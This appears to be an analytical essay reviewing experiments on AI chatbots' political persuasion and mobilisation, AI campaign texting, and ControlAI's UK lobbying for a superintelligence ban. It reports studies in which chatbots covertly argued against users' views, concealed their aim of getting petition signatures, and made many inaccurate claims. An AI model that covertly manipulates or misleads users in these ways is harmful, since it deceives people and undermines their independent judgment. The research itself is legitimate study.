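*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. The researchers recruited 76,977 British adults and tested 19 models on 707 political issues. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average chat lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Across the conditions tested, a chat moved opinion by 9.4 points on average. When the researchers surveyed some participants again a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

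A 200-word message from the model moved opinion by about 7 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it 3 or 4 points more.

Bigger models were slightly more persuasive, with ten times the computing power in training adding about 1.6 points. Post-training, the further training that shapes a model's behavior after it has learned from a large body of text, could matter more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, moved opinion by 8.6 and 11.8 points.

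Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of a dozen or more possible replies would change a person's mind most, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o, but added only about 0.6 points for the big companies' models. A small advocacy group could therefore run a persuasive chatbot cheaply, but training the second model took 56,283 conversations with before-and-after measurements, which few small groups could collect.

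The instructions given to the model also affected how far it moved opinion. The researchers tried eight, including instructions to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, and draw out the person's views before arguing. The most effective was to supply plenty of facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Appealing to moral values and drawing out the person's views first both did worse than that basic instruction.

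Personalisation, which had worried many people, added only 0.43 points. In some versions the model knew a participant's age, gender, party, ideology and reasons for holding a view, but no method of using such information added more than a point. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) also found that GPT-4 messages tailored to each reader were no more persuasive than untailored ones. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear gain from either tailoring or interaction. Hackenburg and colleagues did find a gain from interaction, and their later study was far larger, so it was better able to detect a difference of three or four points.

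### More facts, fewer of them true

The persuasive models made many inaccurate claims. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 claims from the chats, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims accurate overall. When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to rely on facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions.

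The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. The model made about 22 checkable claims in each of these chats, and 30% of them, or six or seven, were inaccurate. An average chat contained fewer than six claims, and about one was false.

The evidence suggests that the false claims weren't what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Conditions with more false claims also weren't more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Falsehoods seem to be a by-product of asking a model for more facts than it can reliably supply.

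If so, an advocate who checked a model's claims and cut the false ones might lose little persuasive power, as long as enough true ones were left. Someone can check a written briefing this way before sending it, but checking is much harder for a chatbot talking to thousands of people at once.

### Voters in three countries

Hause Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments on choice of candidate, which people care about more. Their chatbots argued for one side before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. In the United States, the chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him, according to Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by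 about 10 points.

The Spokesman-Review reports the same results as the share of voters who went from not supporting the chatbot's candidate to supporting them. That share was about one in ten in Canada and Poland and one in 25 in the United States.

The difference probably has a lot to do with how firm people's opinions already were. By autumn 2024 most Americans had known Trump as a politician for nine years, and few voters were still deciding. This is a guess, because the experiments also took place in different electorates at different times, but it fits the general finding that firm opinions are harder to change.

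Here too, the chatbots became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. Chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, despite instructions to stick to facts. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so real campaigns could have different effects.

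### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

Campaigns already persuade people without AI, so chatbots should be compared with the methods campaigns use now. In 2025, chatbots had no advantage in two experiments with 10,417 people, reported in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025). In the first, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points. Five weeks later, about 5 points of each effect remained. In the second, which covered three issues, ordinary 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements did as well as the chatbot on one measure and slightly better on another.

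By March 2026 the result had changed. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people. On the tuition question, the chatbots raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. On the minimum wage, the chatbots moved opinion by 13.6 points. The advertisement meant for comparison failed to load, so the researchers used the result from their 2025 study, which was 5.9 points after adjusting for differences between the two groups of participants. Only the tuition comparison is therefore direct.

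Chen, Kalla and Le credit the improvement to more capable models, which may be right, but they also changed the instructions. The 2025 chatbots were instructed to listen, show compassion and build rapport, following a script based on door-to-door canvassing. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a similar approach did worse than just telling the model to persuade. The 2026 chatbots were told either just to persuade or to use facts. They also wrote more than twice as much, with a median of 614 words in the first experiment, compared with fewer than 300 in 2025. An older model with the new instructions might also have beaten the advertisements, but neither study tested one.

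The two teams got different results on whether telling a model to use information makes it more persuasive. In the 2026 study, this instruction had no overall advantage, even though it was worded exactly as Hackenburg and colleagues had worded it. It helped Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok, but it cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 20.4 points to 11.0. Opinions changed more in chats where the model suggested a concrete step, such as calling a state representative, but not in chats where it cited sources and numbers. The researchers didn't assign these tactics at random, and a model may suggest a step mainly to people who are already changing their minds. Because an instruction that helps one model can hurt another, it makes sense for advocates to test a message on the model that will deliver it.

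### The problem of getting attention

A campaign also has to get people to talk to its chatbot. Chen and colleagues tried this in 2025 with ads on Meta's platforms that offered $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw an ad, 73 (0.9%) exchanged at least two messages with the chatbot.

The same study put the cost of changing one person's mind at $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video advertisements. This comparison strongly favors chatbots because it assumes that they work as well in real life as in a survey, but that advertisements work only 1% as well in real life as in a survey, the lowest estimate from the 12 experts the researchers asked. At the middle estimate of 14%, advertisements would cost about $7 per person persuaded, making chatbots several times more expensive.

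*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether building an argument into a chatbot that people already use for other things can change their opinions. For this field experiment, which finished this autumn, the researchers built a general-purpose assistant and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After giving them four weeks to get used to it, the researchers randomly split 3,160 users into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant quietly argued against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever a conversation gave it a natural opening. The other two groups had an ordinary assistant, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive chat on the topic at the end.

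Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from zero, while one overt conversation moved it by 0.36. On a proposal to pay every adult citizen $1,500 a month, those effects amount to shifts in support of 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The most obvious reason is that the topic seldom came up. The researchers had picked an issue related to jobs and money and were paying people to have ten conversations a week, but after five weeks only a third of the covert group had encountered it. They then added economic news and suggested questions to every user's home page, but 40% of the covert group still never encountered the topic.

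But rarity explains only part of the result. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of hearing the intended argument by 51 percentage points. The overt chat moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. If hearing the argument covertly had worked as well, the covert group as a whole would have moved by about half as much, or 0.18, but it moved by only a fifth of that. Velez and colleagues estimate that the argument moved the people it reached by 0.068 standard deviations.

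Some of the remaining difference between the groups may be due to the effect fading, since the overt group answered straight after the chat and the covert group might have seen the argument weeks earlier. Users who'd had an opening for the topic within a day of the final survey showed a larger effect, about 0.14 for those reached, though that comparison wasn't randomised. The covert argument was also shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income compared with 212 in the overt chat, and it came while the user was busy with something else.

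So to be persuaded by an argument, a person has to think about the subject for long enough to take in several reasons. Survey experiments pay people for that attention, so their results are a poor forecast of how a chatbot will affect opinions in ordinary life. The experiment doesn't rule out that a more determined effort would work, because the assistant was told to raise the topic at most once in a conversation, and a company could train a model to be more persuasive. Even with this restraint, users in the covert group were slightly more likely to call the assistant biased and less willing to keep using it.

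A model that isn't told to argue for a side may not change opinions enough to matter. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) detected no persuasion when models talked without such an instruction. They found that the same models, when told to take a side, moved opinion by more than 10 percentage points compared with the uninstructed versions.

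People's own reports of being persuaded are weaker evidence. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), 43.8% of those who discussed the regulation of generative AI with a model said the conversation had changed their views. In an experiment reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants rated AI advisers as more convincing than human ones, but made the same donation decisions whether they got advice from an AI, a person or nobody.

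### What happens when people distrust the model

Persuasion works even when people can see that someone is trying to persuade them. In the 2025 experiments by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot was also equally persuasive whether it presented itself as a human or as an AI. Advocates would apparently lose little by disclosing that they used a chatbot.

Warning people that a model is biased against their party makes it less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans discussed with ChatGPT an economic belief that most economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT argued for the economists' view. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party, with a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive beside a politician from the other side.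 The warning reduced the change in belief by 28%, from 1.20 points to 0.86 on a scale of 0 to 4. A general notice about bias, which didn't say whom the bias favoured, reduced it significantly less.

Most of the persuasive effect remained despite the warning, but the share may be smaller than those figures imply. Everyone in the experiment talked to ChatGPT, so without a control group, some of the 1.20 points could be ordinary drift. If 0.2 points were drift, for example, the warning removed about a third of the real effect. People who had read the warning wrote more and argued back.

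### Would any of this work on lawmakers?

No one seems to have published an experiment on whether AI can change the opinions of lawmakers, other officials or their staff. The case for expecting an effect therefore depends on how closely their situation resembles that of paid survey participants, and the two differ in most respects.

Lawmakers are unlikely to spend nine minutes with an advocate's chatbot, since fewer than one in a hundred people would do it for a dollar. A written briefing is more realistic. The nearest equivalent in the experiments is the 200-word message that moved British adults by about 7 points, but they were paid to read it, and a busy aide may not read past the first line. Advocates might also reach lawmakers through the chatbots that lawmakers already use for research, as Senator Tuberville does. Advocates don't control those chatbots' instructions, but they might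 try to influence the sources the chatbots draw on. Velez and colleagues say that could have larger effects than the ones they measured, but they didn't test it.

Partisanship also makes lawmakers harder to persuade. Lin and colleagues found small effects in the United States among ordinary voters, who face no political consequences for changing their minds. A lawmaker who does so on a partisan issue can lose allies and donors. Aldahoul and colleagues also found that people changed their views less when a model argued against their own party. And a rival lobbyist can easily tell a lawmaker who is behind a message, which is the kind of warning DiGiuseppe and Robison tested.

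Lawmakers also hear from the other side, which these experiments leave out. If both sides can use AI to produce a good case in seconds, a lawmaker who reads both may end up with roughly the same opinion as before. A group that previously had no one to make its case would still gain, since it would no longer lose by default.

It is less clear that knowing more about politics protects people from being persuaded. Aldahoul and colleagues found that the effect was no smaller among people who followed the news or were interested in politics. An aide who covers a dozen subjects has probably never formed a view on many of the bills that arrive, so a clear page of evidence on an obscure bill might influence that aide about as much as it would anyone else. Zelizer's briefings raised cosponsorship, but the one-page reports handed out by the lobbyist in Camp and colleagues' study had no detectable effect.

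The small role of personalisation may not carry over to lawmakers either. In the experiments, personalisation meant using a person's age, party and opinions to adjust an argument. Congressional staff instead want to know what a bill would do in their district. That is new information about the policy, and information seemed to work best in the British experiments.

False claims would hurt a lobbyist more than they hurt a chatbot in a survey experiment, because the lobbyist needs to meet with the same aides again. If a briefing had the error rate of Hackenburg and colleagues' most persuasive chats, opponents would find several mistakes and report them to the lawmaker's office. The methods that had the biggest effects on the public are therefore a bad model for direct lobbying, unless someone checks every claim.

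A lawmaker who is privately persuaded may still vote with the party or the district. An advocate could instead use chatbots to change opinion in the district and let the lawmaker learn of it from a poll, since Butler and Nickerson showed that legislators respond to such polls, but the change would be too small for a poll to detect. A US House district has roughly 600,000 adults. If all of them saw Chen and colleagues' paid advertisement and responded at the same rate, about 5,300 would have a conversation. A lasting effect of 5 percentage points would then win over about 265 people, or 0.04% of the district's adults. If the newer models have doubled the effect, the change would still be less than a tenth of a percentage point.

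## Experiments on whether AI gets citizens to act

A campaign can pressure a lawmaker without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 60% of the 600,000 adults in a US House district, or 360,000 people, already support a bill. Almost none of them will ever contact the office about it. But if 265 of them, as many as the paid chatbot campaign above might convert, called or wrote in the same week, they would add about a fifth to the mail a typical office was getting in 2013.

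Persuasion means changing what someone believes or favours, while mobilisation means getting them to act, often on a view they already hold. The experiments on political opinion measured persuasion, and researchers have only recently tested whether talking with AI also mobilises people. The participants in the recent tests were ordinary British adults, and none contacted a lawmaker as part of the research.

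### Petitions with real signatures

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, some of whom took part in both. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of eight real petitions from British charities and campaign groups, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, the voting system, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. Most people then chatted with a model instructed to get them to sign without revealing this aim. About a fifth chatted with a model about a neutral topic, such as recycling. The chats lasted seven minutes on average.

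Afterwards, everyone had the chance to sign. People who said yes were counted only if they then went to a separate page, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the organisation and clicked the button.

The persuasive chat raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026. Better models might explain the increase, but the researchers also changed some of the petitions and most of the instructions. One instruction, to give people facts about the issue, stayed the same. Its effect rose from about 12 points to about 16, which could be due to newer models, different petitions or chance.

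The control group got no appeal before being asked to sign, so the experiments show that an AI conversation works better than no appeal, but not whether it works better than a paragraph written by the charity. Hackenburg and colleagues reviewed other petition experiments and found that their own effects were similar to, and often larger than, those of door-to-door canvassing and direct messages, though they caution that the studies vary a great deal.

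The second experiment compared eight strategies. Two provided information, one about the issue and the other about what one person's action can achieve. Five drew on psychological research into what leads people to act: stirring their emotions, helping them plan when and how to act, appealing to their self-image, building up from small commitments, and getting them to imagine regretting not acting. In the eighth, the model could combine any of the others.

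All eight strategies worked. The mixed strategy raised signing the most, by 23.7 points, and facts about the issue raised it the least, by 16.2. Each strategy had only about 1,000 participants, so by a rough calculation the margin of error on the difference between any two is around four points. The gap between best and worst is probably real, but the mixed strategy's lead over planning, which raised signing by 21.2 points, could easily be chance. An advocacy group would gain little by spending a lot of time choosing between strategies.

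### Changing minds and prompting action

The researchers also asked people before and after the chat how much they supported the petition. They found no sign that the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second.

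Those correlations are limited evidence. With 15 data points, an estimate of 0.05 is consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight the range is even wider. The correlations also compare versions of the chatbot rather than individual people, so people who changed their minds could still have been more likely to sign.

The results for information are more convincing. In the first experiment, telling the model to supply facts about the issue moved support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random mix of other persuasive instructions, but the two raised signing by almost the same amount (12 and 13 points). In the second experiment, facts were again among the best ways to change opinions but were the worst way to get signatures. In both experiments, chatbots that participants said taught them more also changed opinions more,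 but they didn't produce more signatures.

Facts still raised signing by 16 points, so a campaign needn't leave them out. But adding more of them doesn't seem to make people more likely to act, even though it was the most effective way to change opinions in the same team's earlier study.

Macdonald (2026) reports a loosely similar result. In three experiments at the University of Toronto, nearly 2,900 young voters with no party discussed their policy priorities with a chatbot. They learned a lot, but this didn't lead them to adopt a party.

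The split may arise because the opinion changes and the extra signatures came largely from different people. When Hackenburg and colleagues divided people by their views before the chat, opinions had changed mostly among those who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who did. This makes sense because supporters have little room to change their minds but may never have been asked to sign anything, and sceptics who warm slightly to a cause may still not want to sign. The researchers checked that the pattern wasn't just a result of supporters already being at the top of the opinion scale. But they hadn't committed to the analysis in advance, so it needs repeating.

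If the pattern holds, the opinion experiments are a poor guide to grassroots lobbying. A campaign would need a message full of checked facts for an undecided legislative aide, and a different message for a supporter who already intends to call but hasn't.

### Why the effect would shrink outside the experiment

As in the opinion experiments, participants were paid, which gave them a reason to listen. They were also at a screen, in the middle of a task, with the petition one click away. Someone who reads a campaign's message while making dinner has more reasons to put off signing.

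Signing a petition is also one of the easiest political acts. The first experiment included two others that required slightly more of people. They could donate part of a bonus of between 50p and £4, and the persuasive chat raised the average donation by 8p. They could also click on the screen up to 100 times, earning 3p for the organisation with each click. The chat added an average of 2.3 clicks, worth about 7p, but this effect was no longer statistically significant when the child poverty petition was excluded. Both effects look much less impressive than 12.8 extra signatures per 100 people, although pennies and percentage points aren't directly comparable.

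A signature isn't worth much to a lawmaker either, for the same reasons that a form letter isn't. It may be worth more to the organisation, which gets an email address and permission to use it. The organisation can later ask signers to write or call, but the experiments don't show how many would.

### AI texting in election campaigns

American election campaigns have begun using AI to hold text conversations with voters. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* describes one such system, from the vendor Convos. A campaign supplies its candidate's biography, policies and event details, the system sends a short opening text, and an AI agent answers anyone who replies. Convos's chief executive, Tom Carroll, says in NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that the agent responds within 30 seconds, in any language. The company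 worked on 10 campaigns in 2025 and was aiming for more than 100 in 2026.

The best-documented case is the April 2026 election for a seat on Wisconsin's Supreme Court. A group called Defend Our Courts hired Convos to help the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that it had texted more than 1.1 million people and that over 10,000 had responded (*Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election*, 2026). Deseret News (2026) gives similar figures and says the conversations took place in less than three weeks.

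That is a response rate of about 0.9%, the same as the share of people who chatted with Chen and colleagues' bot after seeing an advertisement. Figures from other vendors also suggest a typical rate of about 1%. Vector Political told NPR that 5% to 10% of people respond to its texts, but it also reported 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million texts, or about 1%. Both could be true if the company texted each person several times, or if it counts a reply of "stop" as a response but not as a conversation. Subtext, which sells a similar service, advertises a peak response rate of 4.77% and calls that nearly five times the industry standard, which would put the standard at about 1%.

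Taylor won easily, but it is unclear whether the chatbot helped, because nobody compared the people it texted with a similar group it didn't text. The campaign used the texts to try to persuade voters it had identified as undecided, who are the people least likely to act if the petition experiments' findings about supporters hold. Carroll nevertheless calls the service a modern form of grassroots organising, and an advocacy group could use the same software to text its own members about a bill.

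### What an extra signature might cost

The Wisconsin response rate and the petition experiments allow a rough estimate of what such a campaign could achieve. Suppose a group texts 1.1 million people about a petition, and 10,000 of them talk to its chatbot. If the conversations work as well as those in the second experiment, the group gets 1,970 signatures it wouldn't otherwise have had. Assuming the texts and the AI together cost five cents per person texted, the campaign costs $55,000, or about $28 for each extra signature.

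The cost of an extra signature is the price per text divided by the product of the response rate and the effect of a conversation. It is therefore very sensitive to the effect, which is the number least likely to hold outside a paid experiment.

| Effect of each conversation on signing | Extra signatures | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 19.7 points, as in the second experiment | 1,970 | $28 |
| 12.8 points, as in the first experiment | 1,280 | $43 |
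| 2 points, about a tenth of the second experiment | about 200 | about $280 |

The pessimistic figures in the last row are reasonable. People in the experiments exchanged about ten messages with the model on average, while Vector Political says that only 10% to 20% of those who respond to its texts exchange that many. If conversations that long had the full effect and shorter ones had none, 10,000 responses would produce 200 to 400 extra signatures.

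The group might also do as well without AI. In a field experiment during the 2018 midterm elections, Katherine Haenschen and colleagues worked with the nonprofit Vote.org to send ordinary text messages encouraging people to vote. Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* reports that the study covered about 7.1 million people and that, according to official voting records, the texts raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points, or 2.5 extra votes per 1,000 people. The best case in the table is 1.8 extra signatures per 1,000 people texted, even though signing a petition takes far less effort than voting.

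This comparison is crude, because many people already half intend to vote and few have heard of any given petition. But it shows the advantage of a plain text, which can have a small effect on everyone who reads it, while a chatbot can only talk to the 1% who answer. Nobody seems to have published a fair test, in which researchers would send some supporters a plain text with a link and others an invitation to chat, then count what each group did.

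Haenschen's team also found that telling people to vote early led them to vote sooner but didn't raise turnout. An advocacy campaign could similarly overstate its effect if it counted every call that followed its texts, since some of those supporters would have called anyway.

The response rate may fall too. Many voters have begun to ignore campaign texts, and Apple now filters some of them out of the main inbox, according to Campaigns & Elections. Jessica Alter, who chairs a nonprofit that helps Democrats with digital marketing, told NPR that AI is better used to find new ways of reaching people than to "rescue channels that people already hate".

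### From signatures to calls

To call a lawmaker's office, a supporter has to find the number, ring during office hours and explain a position to a stranger who may ask questions. A campaign can easily remove some of this work by connecting callers directly, as in Bergan and Cole's Michigan experiment, and a chatbot could suggest a few points to make. But a chatbot can't make the call less awkward for someone who hates phoning strangers.

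No experiment has measured how much an AI conversation raises the chance of a call. If the effect were a fifth of the effect on signing, or about 4 percentage points, the 10,000 conversations would produce 400 extra calls at about $140 each. If it were only about 0.4 points, they would produce 40 extra calls at nearly $1,400 each.

Even 400 calls across Wisconsin would average only about four for each of the lower house's 99 members, while the smallest target in the Michigan experiment was 22 calls per legislator. A campaign could concentrate on one district instead, but at a 0.9% response rate and a 4-point effect, it would have to text about 60,000 people to get 22 extra calls. That is roughly the entire population of a Wisconsin Assembly district, including children, so the number of constituents would limit the campaign before its budget did.

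Texting all 600,000 adults in a US House district would cost $30,000 and produce about 220 extra calls, but the representative's office already hears from far more people than that every week.

Texting known supporters should work much better, because they should be more likely both to reply and to act. If 5% of them replied and a conversation raised their chance of calling by 10 percentage points, a group would need to text only 4,400 people to get 22 extra calls, at about $10 per extra call. But 4,400 people is one in 14 residents of a Wisconsin Assembly district, and very few advocacy groups have that many supporters in one district.

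## Campaigns for AI safety rules and what AI could add

ControlAI is a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) because it thinks such systems could wipe out humanity. About 50,000 people in the UK subscribe to its emails, or 77 for each seat in the House of Commons. That is too few to send each MP a large number of emails, and the campaign has relied mainly on staff meeting lawmakers one at a time.

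ControlAI's campaign is the best-documented campaign for AI safety rules, but most of the documentation comes from ControlAI and people close to it. ControlAI also didn't choose at random which lawmakers to contact, and those lawmakers are British, whereas most of the field experiments took place in US state legislatures.

### Briefing lawmakers one at a time

*What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes more than 150 meetings that García Martínez, a ControlAI staff member, held between September 2024 and February 2026. Of the 140 that were first briefings, 126 were with a lawmaker in person and 14 were with staff alone. About 42% were with MPs, 35% with members of the unelected House of Lords, and 22% with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

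ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it started. García Martínez recalls that the first ten supporters were the hardest to win and that the next 30 or 40 came steadily through repeated briefings. After that, supporters began introducing their colleagues, which is consistent with Zelizer's experiments on legislators copying one another.

At the briefings, ControlAI asks lawmakers to sign a short public statement. Signatories note that leading scientists and AI executives have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, warn that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. The statement doesn't mention a ban, which ControlAI began to press for later. When staff tested the wording, aides and MPs told them that nobody would sign anything containing the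 word "extinction", but more than 100 lawmakers had signed the statement by February 2026.

Many of the people being briefed knew little about the subject. García Martínez found that parliamentarians were surprised to learn that no engineer programs an AI system to deceive its users, and quotes an American advocate who had been asked by a district office director for help explaining what a data centre is. This fits the information theory of lobbying, and it means the briefings may have worked partly because they came early, before AI incidents were regularly in the news.

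In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, lgonza and a co-author report that ControlAI's campaign had 125 signatories by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, and about 48.5% of the politicians it met who didn't already support the campaign signed afterward.

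At that rate, 160 meetings would produce at most 78 signatures, so at least 47 of the 125 signatories must have signed some other way, such as by replying to an email or agreeing before the meeting began.

A 48.5% success rate is remarkable next to Camp and colleagues' 2018 experiment, in which a lobbyist could not get a single legislator to post a tweet. But lawmakers who agree to meet a group worried about superintelligence are probably more open to the idea than those who ignore the invitation, and a good article might have been enough to persuade some of those who signed. ControlAI doesn't seem to have tried inviting lawmakers in a random order, which would have let it measure the effect of its briefings by checking whether lawmakers invited earlier also spoke up about AI earlier.

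### What 10,000 emails achieved

ControlAI also has an online tool that helps people write to their representatives. Its UK subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails, and lgonza and the co-author estimate that these led directly to about five to ten signatures. Each signature therefore took about 1,000 to 2,000 emails, compared with about two meetings per signature.

The emails look less wasteful when measured in hours. According to *Writing Your Representatives*, adding a name to a prewritten letter takes about two minutes, so 1,000 to 2,000 emails would take supporters 33 to 67 hours. About three full-time staff worked on the briefings for 16 months, which is roughly 7,200 hours, or nearly 60 hours per signature. The two methods may therefore need similar amounts of human effort, although volunteers cost the campaign nothing once recruited.

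The estimate of five to ten also covers only direct effects. García Martínez thinks the emails made MPs easier to engage. If so, constituents were partly responsible for some of the signatures credited to briefings. Peers have no constituents, so this could have helped only with elected lawmakers.

### Was it unusually fast?

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient. They belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some of its staff helped found, and ControlAI commented on their draft. They disclose all of this and invite criticism.

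Two of the eight campaigns are hard to compare with ControlAI because they didn't recruit national lawmakers. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up 1,152 local councillors in two months, and Greenpeace collected 223,737 pledges from voters. The table lists the others, with monthly rates calculated from the post's figures.

| Campaign | What lawmakers did | Supporters | Period | Supporters per month | MPs per month | Parliamentary staff |
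|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Signed a statement on superintelligence | 125 | 16 months | 7.8 | 2.9 | About 3 |
| Zero Hour | Backed a climate and nature bill | 246 | 5.5 years | 3.7 | 2.9 | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge | Backed a referendum on the EU | 87 | 12 months | 7.3 | 7.3 | 3–5 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | Signed a motion for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 9.8 | 9.8 | 10–20 |
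| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Signed letters against net zero policies | About 50 | 3 years | 1.4 | Not given | 0.5–2, informal |
| Conservative Environment Network | Endorsed broad principles | 130 at its peak | 15 years | 0.7 | 0.7 | 3–5 |
| Results UK | Joined parliamentary groups | 375 | 40 years | 0.8 | Not given | 6–8 |

ControlAI's lead depends on counting peers and members of the devolved legislatures. Among MPs, who face voters, it recruited at the same rate as Zero Hour and less than half as fast as the People's Pledge. For each year of parliamentary staff time, ControlAI gained about 31 supporters and Zero Hour between 22 and 45. The 16-month count starts in December 2024, but García Martínez dates the first briefings to September. Counting from September would lower ControlAI's rate from 7.8 supporters a month to 6.3.

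The best defence of the original conclusion is that ControlAI campaigned on a harder subject. Zero Hour started after Parliament had passed a climate law and declared a climate emergency. Before the People's Pledge began, 61% of the public supported a referendum, and Boris Johnson signed the pledge within ten days. When ControlAI started, only one sitting legislator anywhere, US Representative Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI.

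But a new subject also has advantages. Parties had not yet taken sides, so an MP could sign without defying their party. This may also be why a few calls worked in Michigan on an anti-bullying bill that had attracted little attention.

Recruitment has also slowed. ControlAI passed 100 supporters in December 2025 and added about five a month until May. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) put the total at more than 125 in July, and ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* page still listed over 125 in August. ControlAI may have run out of easy recruits, or its staff may have shifted to working on the legislation that the signatures were meant to bring about.

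### From a signature to a law

Supporters soon began to raise the issue in Parliament. In January 2026 the House of Lords held two debates on advanced AI. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened the second by thanking ControlAI for its support, then asked the government to seek an international moratorium on superintelligence.

Several speakers agreed with Hunt about the danger but not the remedy. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium desirable but impossible in the short term, because the United States would not cooperate under President Trump. Lord Tarassenko, after talking to colleagues at the government's AI Security Institute, judged a moratorium unenforceable and instead supported a commission on the ethics of superintelligence. He also wanted the government to consult on the pros and cons of legally requiring companies to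 open their models to safety testing.

In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a ControlAI supporter, tabled an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties cosponsored it, but the Commons had not considered it when lgonza and a co-author wrote their assessment.

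On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI drafted it, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. The bill would create criminal offences punishable by large fines or prison, and require the government to seek a global ban. This is a clear example of legislative subsidy, since a backbench MP with a handful of staff could hardly have written it alone. But bills from individual MPs very rarely become law, because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support.

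The government opposed the proposed superintelligence ban. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Backing a ban is a bigger commitment for a lawmaker than signing the original statement, so these signatures probably mean more than the first 70 that ControlAI collected.

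Ministers nevertheless resisted. Breese reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued in the autumn that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, since it lacked the data centres and its copyright law stood in the way. Narayan refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A lawyer told Breese that the copyright argument overstated the law, because a developer who trains on unlicensed material risks being sued but probably commits no crime.

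On 19 November the MP Ben Lake, another signatory, was due to lead the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*). On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI companies must keep humans in control, be open about risks and accept checks by independent experts, and that AI should be used for good (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). These are principles for international talks and fall well short of the ban that ControlAI wants.

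Crediting ControlAI with the prime minister's change of tone would be a mistake. Burnham attributed it to the AI Security Institute, other leaders and the AI companies, some of which had said intervention was needed. Byrne's committee had recommended similar principles two weeks earlier. By then an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning, and AI agents had attacked government systems in several countries. Two years of briefings may have prepared MPs to take these events seriously, but the events might have had much the same effect without the briefings.

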